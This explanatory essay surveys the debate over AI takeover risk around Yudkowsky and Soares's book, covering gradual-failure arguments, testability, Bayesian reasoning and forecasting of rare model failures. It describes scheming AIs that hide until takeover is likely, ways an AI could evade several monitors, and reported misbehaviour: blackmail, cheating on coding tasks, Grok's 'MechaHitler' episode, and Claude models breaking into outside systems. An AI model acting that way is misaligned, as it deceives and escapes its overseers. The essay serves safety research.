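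Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress does not remove the problem, because safety methods developed while people can observe failures and learn from them must still work once a failure would kill the observers. The book compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them much richer, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the ladder ends.

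A commenter who shared Yudkowsky's concern said Barak seemed to be claiming that solving problems A, B and C would teach researchers enough to solve a separate problem D, an AI that tries to take over once it can. Barak disagreed, replying that there would be a long series of similar problems, A₁ to Aₙ, and that each time researchers would only have to get from those to Aₙ₊₁. Barak argued that if models were developing a tendency to pursue their own goals in secret, it would grow or shrink gradually from one model to the next, and people would be able to see it. Barak found it implausible that one model would care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and lie in wait so that one of them could act several generations later. But Barak accepted that once AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure, they could do almost unlimited damage if they all turned malicious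 at the same time.

This answer makes each step in ability smaller, but a small increase in ability can still cause a large change in behavior. The same commenter imagined an AI whose chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. It looks harmless for 22 days. If the company can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it makes its attempt on day 18, when the true chance is 18%. If the attempt fails, the company can study it.

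Barak replied that there would be many copies of each AI, and similar AIs from several companies, so people might detect some of them even if every one calculated correctly whether to escape. Having many AIs helps most when they differ. Copies of one model share the same weights and probably make similar decisions, so a thousand copies do not give people a thousand independent chances to catch one.

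Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's, described a harder case in which scheming AIs are willing to let their successors take over, those above capability level X can hide reliably, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The schemers just below X would be the most informative and also the hardest to catch. Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic but not wholly implausible, and thought researchers would probably be able to study reasonably similar schemers in advance. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but still expected useful results from current models, even if they showed that the problem was getting worse.

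One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming doubted that failures would stay visible. As models get better at recognizing tests and developers train against the misbehavior they see, the observed rate could fall to zero and look like progress. The near-zero blackmail scores of recent Claude models are consistent with this but don't show that it has happened.

Events since then give Barak some support. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026 were serious failures by real systems, and they happened while people could still investigate and respond. But the company's first review missed one of the seven runs, so a failure can go unnoticed for a while.

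Yudkowsky and Soares accept that early failures are possible, but in *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the book's supplement, they argue that the size of such failures need not reflect how close AI is to superintelligence. An AI a tenth of the way there doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human-like didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon. They also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes because they understood every component and were already close to a working spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behavior becomes rare. For Barak's sequence to work, developers must both see failures and understand them well enough that the fix still works on the next model.

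### From an unknown rate to a high risk

The before-and-after argument supports the claim that nobody can use sampling to measure how often AI would misbehave when it could succeed at takeover. People can easily confuse this with another claim in the dispute, that tests on earlier systems provide no information about that rate, which the argument does not support.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often moves between two similar claims. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. In the September discussion, the commenter who pressed Barak about problem D called the second claim a caricature of the book's position. Other critics of current safety plans named test results that would change their expectations, which implies that they think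 tests can be informative.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples also count against the second claim. They write that engineers with robust tools and strong theories sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they couldn't test. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Such a textbook would supply the missing theory without containing a sample of takeover opportunities from the present. Yudkowsky and Soares complain in their book that researchers are nowhere near having that theory.

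The first claim is strong, but it does not imply that the risk is high. A rate that nobody can sample could be anything from zero to 100%. To conclude that it is high, we have to assume that training tends to give AI goals that a takeover would serve, that an AI with such goals would act on them once it could succeed, and that the safety measures of the time would not prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend assumptions like these with other arguments, such as a comparison between AI training and human evolution. Those arguments may be good, but the lack of a population to sample does not strengthen them.

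In his exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky described one way the gap could lead to disaster. Suppose that two dozen things change between the period when failure is survivable and the period when it isn't. Researchers notice early signs of twelve, and they imagine six more and test for them in advance. The remaining six surprise them. Yudkowsky concluded that if only two thirds of the researchers' solutions survive those surprises, everyone dies, and he doubted that even that many would survive.

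Another participant objected that two thirds might be plenty. If several monitors watch an AI for signs of malice, and people shut it down as soon as any of them raises an alarm, only one has to work. If six safety measures each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the change, the chance that all six work is about 9%, while the chance that at least one works is about 99.9%. The second figure may be too high, because an AI that learned to evade one monitor might evade all six in the same way. Shlegeris also questioned the starting figure, since machine learning doesn't usually produce so many abrupt changes at once.

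*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of the book, finds a similar gap in its main thesis. The review is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after researchers have spent years working with powerful AI and dealing with its failures. The book's conclusion also depends on the assumption that none of these differences would change the outcome, and the review argues that the book says almost nothing to support this. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that its probability is above 98%.

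The missing rate does support a weaker conclusion, which *I enjoyed most of IABIED* endorses. Extinction would be so bad that people should demand that AI developers show its probability is extremely low, and developers are not on track to have justified confidence that their systems are safe. That demand doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk, and developers don't meet it if they can say only that the rate is somewhere between zero and 100%.

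## The charge that the risk claim cannot be tested

Some people demand that developers prove the risk is extremely low, while others put the burden of proof on those who say there is a risk. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked people who warn of the risk, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone, and complained that these questions mostly went unanswered, apart from the retort that nobody can prove a disaster won't happen. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described the essay as a manifesto by someone who wants people to stop "freaking out" about AI.

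Andreessen does not say in his first two questions what would count as a fair test. No reasonable critic would ask for an experiment that gives a superintelligence a real chance to kill everyone. His question about the danger zone is more practical, because he is asking for a warning sign that people could act on, which has to come before a takeover.

### Predictions about models that already exist

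Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the demand more precise in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. In comments on a forum repost, Barnett acknowledged that he stood to profit, but said he had been publicly skeptical of AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company.

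Critics who make this charge require any prediction about superintelligence to follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They do not ask for evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists, which they say would be unreasonable. They call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none that can be tested on earlier ones. The word "functionally" matters because a century of peaceful life alongside superintelligence would count heavily against the book's thesis, but nobody can wait for that result before deciding whether to build superintelligence.

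Barnett and colleagues then argue that evidence from earlier systems exists and supports their view. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and developers keep giving models new tools. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that people would catch models plotting to kill everyone, yet this rarely, if ever, happens. They also argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company repeatedly released models, observed problems and patched them in later versions.

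The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of misbehavior by current models, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, and the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is recognizably human (Hitler, for example, was a person) and that a theory of "human drives" fits it better.

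This reply is hard to reconcile with the charge of unfalsifiability. If the six cases fit one theory better than the other, they are a test, and the theory of alien drives did badly on it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory is so loosely stated that its supporters would have claimed any result as a success, and they do accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining data only after the fact. But "human drives" is also loose, because people have done almost everything at some time. Grok's behavior could be used as evidence only if someone had written down beforehand what one theory led them to expect and the other did not.

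S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay, offers a better candidate for an alien drive. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. Few people would expect that from a system with ordinary human motives. But S.K. doesn't cite anyone who used the theory of alien drives to predict this behavior, so this is again an explanation after the fact.

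### Cookies at the office

S.K. also responds directly to the argument from daily use. No known model could survive without people or take over the world, and a model that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing by it. On this view, we should expect to see no takeover attempts today, whatever drives the models have.

Barnett and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many goals, including generosity, could lead someone to share food, but they argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. They apply the same standard to the idea that AI systems hide murderous motives across millions of conversations.

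As the comparison shows, a hidden motive isn't likely just because it is possible. But two kinds of evidence about the coworker are missing for AI. The coworker could have poisoned the office on any working day, so years of harmless cookies are informative, while a current model has had no comparable opportunity. People also share food at work all the time and almost never poison it, and the low estimate for the coworker comes from that large reference population. There is no such population of AI systems able to take over.

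S.K.'s answer goes too far if it means that a clean record carries no information. Barak's point about imperfect hiding implies that if today's models had strong drives toward takeover, there would be some chance of botched attempts. The two sides disagree mainly about how large that chance is.

The evidence from repeated correction has a similar weakness. GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction, so part of the improvement in control since then is an improvement in ability. The rest does show that developers can fix failures they see. S.K. responds with AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its models step by step, and one of them becomes misaligned without anyone noticing because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. A story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it does show that the argument from repeated correction depends on people being able to see the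 failures.

Another reader of the essay complained that researchers who worry about AI have no way to satisfy their critics. The relevant behavior may not appear naturally until systems are very capable, and critics dismiss laboratory demonstrations as artificial, although these aim only to show that the behavior is plausible. The reader concluded that a logical argument can be good evidence without an experiment. That is true, but a valid argument makes its conclusion only as credible as its premises. One premise here is that training tends to produce dangerous goals, and researchers can study training in existing models.

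### How far one observation should move an estimate

A single counterexample falsifies a universal claim, but a claim about probability has to be tested differently. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one refutes the forecast. After several hundred such forecasts, one can check whether it rained on about a fifth of those days, but there is no such series for the arrival of superintelligence.

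An observation can still make a theory more or less credible. How much depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the theory is true, divided by how probable it is if the theory is false. Write H for the theory and E for the observation. Then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds on the theory before the observation, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the theory that current training methods produce drives favoring a takeover. The observation is several years of heavy use without a takeover attempt. Under the rival theory, that training produces no such drives, the probability of this observation was 100%.

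| Chance of no attempts if the theory is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.9 | about 18% |
| 30% | 0.3 | about 7% |

S.K. places the theory in or near the top row, and Barnett and colleagues place it in the bottom row or lower. Both can do the arithmetic correctly on the same clean record and still disagree about whether the record matters. They disagree about what the theory predicted, so more observations of the same kind would not settle the dispute. The theory's supporters could settle it by committing to a figure in advance.

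The amount of use matters less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. If each year were an independent test, and the theory gave each a 90% chance of passing without an attempt, ten quiet years would lower the theory's probability from 20% to about 8%. But if the theory is that an AI waits until it can succeed, every quiet year before then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten such years leave the probability at 20%. A billion conversations are then no better evidence than a thousand. They are strong evidence only against the theory that models sometimes slip where people can see it.

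In the top row, the theory makes the clean record as likely as its rival does, so the record neither weakens nor supports it. More generally, a theory that fits every possible observation equally well gains no support from any of them. In an earlier online exchange between Barnett and supporters of Yudkowsky's institute, one participant used this point against both sides, arguing that if observations had made the institute's researchers more confident, different observations would have made them less confident, so their theory was testable. Another participant pointed out an exception, that people can also change their minds by reasoning, as a mathematician does on finding a proof.

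Good and bad behavior need not change the theory's probability by equal amounts. Suppose the chance of at least one takeover attempt by a weak model is 10% under the theory and 0.1% under its rival. An attempt would raise the theory's probability from 20% to about 96%, while no attempt would lower it only to about 18%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat friendly behavior as weak evidence, as they do when they write that a model repeatedly trained to sound friendly reveals little by sounding friendly. But they can't count six kinds of misbehavior in their favor and give no weight to the absence of such misbehavior. If those cases were three times as likely under the theory as under its rival, their absence in newer models should lower the theory's probability.

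Yudkowsky has partly anticipated this. S.K. quotes him as giving a decent chance that AI companies will eventually get chatbot-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Visible failures would then be likely to decline under either theory, so a decline would do little to show which is right. But if the patches only hide the weirdness, it should reappear in situations they don't cover. Anthropic's experiments on training away blackmail gave mixed results on this prediction. Training on near copies of the test improved only the test score, as Yudkowsky would expect, but training on the advice conversations also improved behavior elsewhere, which fits better with the view that developers can change how a model behaves in general.

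### When being untestable is not a mark against a claim

The AI safety researcher Vojta Kovařík asked other forum users when it is a mistake to treat a claim's unfalsifiability as evidence against it. He granted that this is usually sensible, since anyone can invent claims that no test could rule out, such as conspiracy theories or an invisible dragon in a garage. But he suspected AI risk was an exception, and he wanted examples of theories now known to be true that people in slightly different circumstances couldn't have tested.

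Kovařík's best example was Newton's theory of gravity among people who had spent their lives in an underground bunker. They would see things fall but never see two objects in the room pull each other together. The theory that all masses attract would seem stranger and more complicated than "things fall", and it would make no prediction they could realistically check. Another participant replied that they could check it with the Cavendish experiment, which measures the faint attraction between heavy balls in a laboratory. Kovařík conceded that this somewhat weakened the example. The bunker dwellers' main difficulty would be thinking of the experiment, and the same may be true of some claims about AI that people now call untestable.

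A better example comes from astronomy. According to a widely held view, in about 100 billion years distant galaxies will have faded from sight and the nearby ones will have merged. Astronomers living then would see a single lump of matter in empty space. The claim that billions of other galaxies exist would be true, but they would have no way to test it.

Kovařík gave a specific reason to expect the same difficulty for AI. He was defending the claim that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it well enough, would lead to human extinction. Researchers could try to test this in small simulated worlds, but safety is too easy to achieve there. Many such worlds contain no people who could die, or no resources worth seizing. In others, a simple formula can check whether the simulated people are still alive, so the designer can add a large penalty for killing them. A good result in such a world is weak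 evidence about the real one. A simulation rich enough to rule out these shortcuts would be too complex to analyze mathematically, and current AI couldn't pursue a goal well enough inside it. So even if the claim were true, we should expect the best available arguments for it to be untestable.

Kovařík concluded from this that untestability should not make anyone more worried, but that people who had lowered their estimates because of it should partly undo that. This is reasonable, because if a claim would be equally hard to test whether it was true or false, the difficulty has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The difficulty counts against a claim only when a true claim of that kind would probably have left some trace by now. A true claim about the galaxies would probably not have, so the difficulty does not count against it. Whether the same holds for AI risk depends,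 like the weight of the clean record, on how likely weaker models are to reveal dangerous drives.

Someone who replied to Kovařík suggested that a better target for suspicion is a claim that nobody can test in practice but that its supporters hold with high confidence. This description fits Yudkowsky, who puts the probability of a takeover above 98%, better than it fits people who think the risk is merely serious. If his confidence can't come from tests of the claim itself, it must come from a theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

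Yudkowsky has argued that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. In the exchange with Barnett, his supporters gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which will almost certainly decay within the hour, though nobody can say exactly when. They also pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, but everyone can predict that it will beat a human opponent. Barnett had called the argument a cop-out, and another participant supported him with examples of forecasts that covered the intermediate steps too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, and people who forecast millions of Covid infections in five months also had a figure for two months.

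Some endpoints are easier to predict, but every example comes with a reference population, a record of many past cases. Physicists can be sure about an atom's decay because they have measured huge numbers of decays, and chess players can be sure Stockfish will win because it has played so many games. Barnett similarly complained that he had seen no comparable reason to expect AI development to settle into one predictable end state, let alone one in which everyone is dead.

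Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of AI 2027, objected to the word "unfalsifiable", arguing that it describes a relation between two theories. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety make the same predictions until it is too late, then neither can be tested against the other, and the theory of safety is just as unfalsifiable. In that case, he said, critics should say that they find doom unlikely to begin with and expect no evidence to change this. Another participant, Martin Randall, replied that the relation isn't always symmetrical. If one theory implies that the sky is green, a second that it is not green, and a third that it could be either, then looking up can refute the first or the second but never the third.

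Likelihood ratios accommodate both points. If a green sky has a 50% chance under the third theory and is impossible under the second, a blue sky favors the second by two to one. Theories that rule things out gain on vaguer ones when their predictions are correct. The skeptics can claim this advantage only if they predicted something that the theory of doom did not.

Kokotajlo also thought that critics had forgotten how much of the original theory they once disputed. He said they first denied that human-level AI was coming, then accepted that part as evidence accumulated and called the rest unfalsifiable. He has a fair point about the forecast of AI's abilities, but its success is weak evidence that such an AI would kill everyone, because many people now accept the forecast but reject that claim. Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate either today's language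 models or how easy it would be to make AI with these abilities behave in a friendly way.

### Results that critics said would change their expectations

In the September discussion of the book, someone asked what evidence from current AI would make Yudkowsky and like-minded critics less pessimistic. One commenter proposed a fairly concrete test. Models should almost never fail at alignment-related tasks within their abilities. They should not refuse proper requests or answer improper ones, trigger psychosis in users, delete whole codebases or lie in their written reasoning. The commenter wrote that since developers say they will keep such problems under control, they should first show that they can do so with current models.

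Restricting the test to tasks a model can do separates alignment failures from competence failures. A model that deletes a codebase because it misread a command needs a different fix from one that understood the command and ignored it. The restriction also begins to define a reference population, though someone would still have to list and weight the tasks. Otherwise, a developer could pass by choosing easy tasks, and a critic could always find another failure.

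A near-zero score on one test falls well short of this standard. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, avoided blackmail but interfered with an approved experiment. The commenter said that meeting the standard across a broad set of new tasks would make developers' plans more plausible but probably wouldn't change the commenter's overall view. It is normal for evidence about a probability to shift an estimate without reversing it, and this answers part of Andreessen's question, although Barnett and colleagues might see it as another way to avoid refutation.

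The same commenter suggested testing instead whether humans fully understand the workings of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. A model can't pass this test by behaving well for an audience, since the test measures what researchers know. That knowledge matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that success on the first try would require a strong theory.

Another participant warned against making zero failures the goal, because a falling rate can look like progress when developers have only trained against the failures they see. The person who proposed the test replied that this was a real concern at another level of the problem, and that developers were still failing by their own measures. They can both be right, since a high failure rate on tasks within a model's abilities is a bad sign on almost any theory, but a rate of zero is reassuring only to the extent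 that real improvement was more likely to produce it than concealment or training on the test. A developer who wants a zero to count as evidence of improvement must therefore make the other explanations unlikely, for example by letting outsiders write scenarios that the company hasn't seen.

### The missing population behind a safety claim

Barnett and colleagues say that the six kinds of misbehavior "are also rare", and that most chatbots people talk to will not be wildly antisemitic. This is probably true of present use, although nobody has counted. The denominator is everything people now do with today's models in today's scaffolds. The low rate is reassuring about superintelligence only if it carries over to other models, with other tools, in situations that have not yet arisen. Assuming that it does means extrapolating beyond the data, which is what they criticize Yudkowsky and Soares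 for doing.

The Grok episode shows how a low average rate of misbehavior can be a poor basis for a forecast. According to S.K., the episode resulted from the company's own faulty instructions, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. No user had to trick the model. A company can change the instructions behind a very large number of conversations at once, so failures can come in clusters, and a low average over past conversations is of little use in predicting the effect of the next change.

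Barnett and colleagues could answer that they have a theory as well as a low misbehavior rate. The theory is that training shapes a network's behavior directly and in detail, so developers mostly get what they train for. They compare this to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very probably grow up to condemn it too. S.K. objects that upbringing is a much less reliable guide to conduct in other matters, such as sex outside marriage. A theory of this kind is the right support for a claim about untested systems, because it gives a reason to think old results will carry over. But Barnett and colleagues need to meet the standard they set for others and say what behavior in current models would count against their theory.

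Barnett and colleagues do make one forecast, that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a task by cheating. The forecast would be easier to check if it were more exact. When Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises in 2026, their behavior could have been called reward hacking, since they were trying to complete the exercise, or equally something new and more serious. A prediction compatible with both descriptions has the same fault that Barnett and colleagues find in the book.

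Skeptics can also go wrong by treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. Alexander replies that if astronomers spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would know what would happen, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship was safe.

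No one can look up how often such ships kill everyone, either. For AI, Alexander shows that people can get almost any base rate they like. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. In the earlier exchange, Barnett used the first kind of record when he inferred a low starting probability of doom from the history of technological progress. That may be the better comparison, but he would have to argue for it, because the record doesn't show that AI should be grouped with inventions like the printing press.

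Alexander's own rule for total ignorance doesn't justify alarm either. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. But "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't all have a probability of 50%, since at most one of them can be true. Alexander makes a similar objection to people who list a hundred possible outcomes and give each 1%. He also doesn't use the rule for AI. He says his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction comes from having thought about the question a lot.

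Barnett and colleagues don't commit the fallacy in its pure form, since they offer evidence and a theory. They also argue only against the claim that AI will kill everyone with very high probability, and refuting that claim would not rule out a large risk. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and says that nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. In the earlier exchange, Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above zero but below 20%, and still thought that the expected benefits outweighed the risk. No experiment on current models would refute that estimate either, and human survival would be as consistent with it as with an estimate of 1%.

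Some participants in the September discussion did name observations that could count against their views. Barak expected increasingly large failures before any extinction, while Kokotajlo did not expect such warnings. He doubted that any AI would scheme against its company, seize a data center or win the trust of the company's leaders, and then be caught before another AI could succeed at takeover. If he expected such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think that people had several chances to learn how to control AI that powerful.

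A string of failed takeovers would therefore favor Barak's view over Kokotajlo's. An absence of takeover attempts would be harder to interpret, because Barak would expect it if alignment was succeeding, and Kokotajlo would expect it even if alignment was failing.

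## Forecasting rare failures from a small test of the same model

Predictions about failed takeovers could take years to check, but researchers need only days to check a much narrower prediction about how an existing model will behave when people send it far more queries of a kind that testers have already tried. A test usually covers hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day, so the test can easily miss a rare failure that still happens in use. Even much larger tests can miss rare failures. OpenAI researchers point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million simulated ones.

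In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast rare failures before any have occurred. They kept the model and the kind of query fixed and changed only the number of queries.

### How close each query comes to a failure

A single response either shows the behavior or doesn't, so a thousand harmless responses all look alike, and testers can conclude from them only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so if testers send each query many times, they might get a harmful answer once in 50 tries from one query and once in a million from another. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is m(x; M, S) in the misbehavior rate formula, where the situation x is a query. A query with an elicitation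 probability of 1% is a near miss, even if the one response a tester saw was harmless.

Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

P[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n

Q(n) is the top 1/n quantile of p(x), the elicitation probability of a randomly drawn query x. A batch of n queries contains on average one query with an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), so Q(n) is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in the batch. Testing 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but it is harder to estimate Q(100,000) without testing 100,000 queries.

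### A straight line through the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability can't exceed 1, but the score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a line drawn through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel, and that the share of queries above a given score, S(ψ), therefore falls roughly exponentially at the top end. Each fixed increase in the score cuts the share by the same factor, which makes the logarithm of the share a straight line:

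log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

At the top 1/n quantile, the share is 1/n by definition, and its logarithm is −log n. Solving for the score gives

ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b) / a

So every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest score.

The case for the Gumbel type rests partly on an analogy. As developers train a language model for longer, its prediction error falls along a predictable curve called a power law. Picking the most dangerous of n queries is also a kind of search, and Jones and colleagues suggest that its results might improve with effort in a similar way. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but we need data to check whether the line stays straight.

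The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000, the second highest the top 1 in 500, and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100. Ordinary least squares on those ten points gives a and b. The other 990 scores affect only the ranking, because typical queries may reveal little about the worst ones.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.01% (10⁻⁴) and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.1% (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk from −4 to −3, which is three quarters of its original size. If the score follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its previous size with each further tenfold increase in the query's rarity.

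| Query | Exponent of ten | Elicitation probability | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% | −1.93 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | about 0.56% | −1.64 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | about 2.1% | −1.36 |

If the probability had kept growing tenfold, it would have reached 10% at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% at 1 in 10 million. The 2.1% is the chance that the model fails on roughly the worst of 100,000 queries, not its misbehavior rate across the whole deployment. The model may be far safer on nearly all the other queries.

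### How well the forecasts predicted the worst query

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then computed the exact probability that a model would respond to each query with one fixed sentence containing that answer, without sampling responses. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

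The researchers divided the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. From each test set, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 deployment queries.

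The researchers compared the line through the top ten scores with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to estimate the highest score to expect. The baseline underestimated the worst query in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't safe enough. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate.

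The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.4 for the baseline. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of over 1,000. The absolute errors were small, averaging under two percentage points, because a model very rarely produces one exact sentence. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the line's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude but hardly changed the baseline's.

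### Other measures of risk

A developer may care more about how many bad queries there are than about the worst one, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, such as 50%. They did this for cases where a test set would contain fewer than one such query on average. They used the probability of a key word in the answer because whole sentences were too unlikely. The line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 to 11,000 for the baseline bell curve. The bell curve did so badly because a moderate error in the highest scores leads to a huge error in the forecast of how often queries reach them.

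Another measure is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to cause a failure. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, it is about 63%. With 1,000 test queries and simulated deployments of up to 500,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.5 for the baseline.

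A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help, because a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though the deployment sets were smaller, with 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

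The experiment most relevant to the dispute over scheming tested misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the errors were closer, at 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

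All the models in these experiments date from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced them several times since. The error figures come from testing those models on queries written by another model, so they don't show how accurate the method would be for a current model in public use.

### Measuring each query with fewer samples

The forecasts depend on knowing the elicitation probabilities in the test, and sampling enough responses to measure small probabilities takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduced the compute needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They alter a model's internal signals to weaken its tendency to refuse, sample responses from this unsafe version, and use another model to judge which ones are harmful. They weight each harmful response by the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the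 probability that the unsafe version would. The average weight over all samples, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

Like reweighting a mix of situations, this method needs overlap. The unsafe version must be able to produce every response that the original could. Angell and colleagues have access to both models, so they can guarantee this by mixing some of the original model's word probabilities into the unsafe version's.

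The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would most likely find no failures. The experiments also showed that asking once can miss most of the requests a model would answer harmfully after many tries. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

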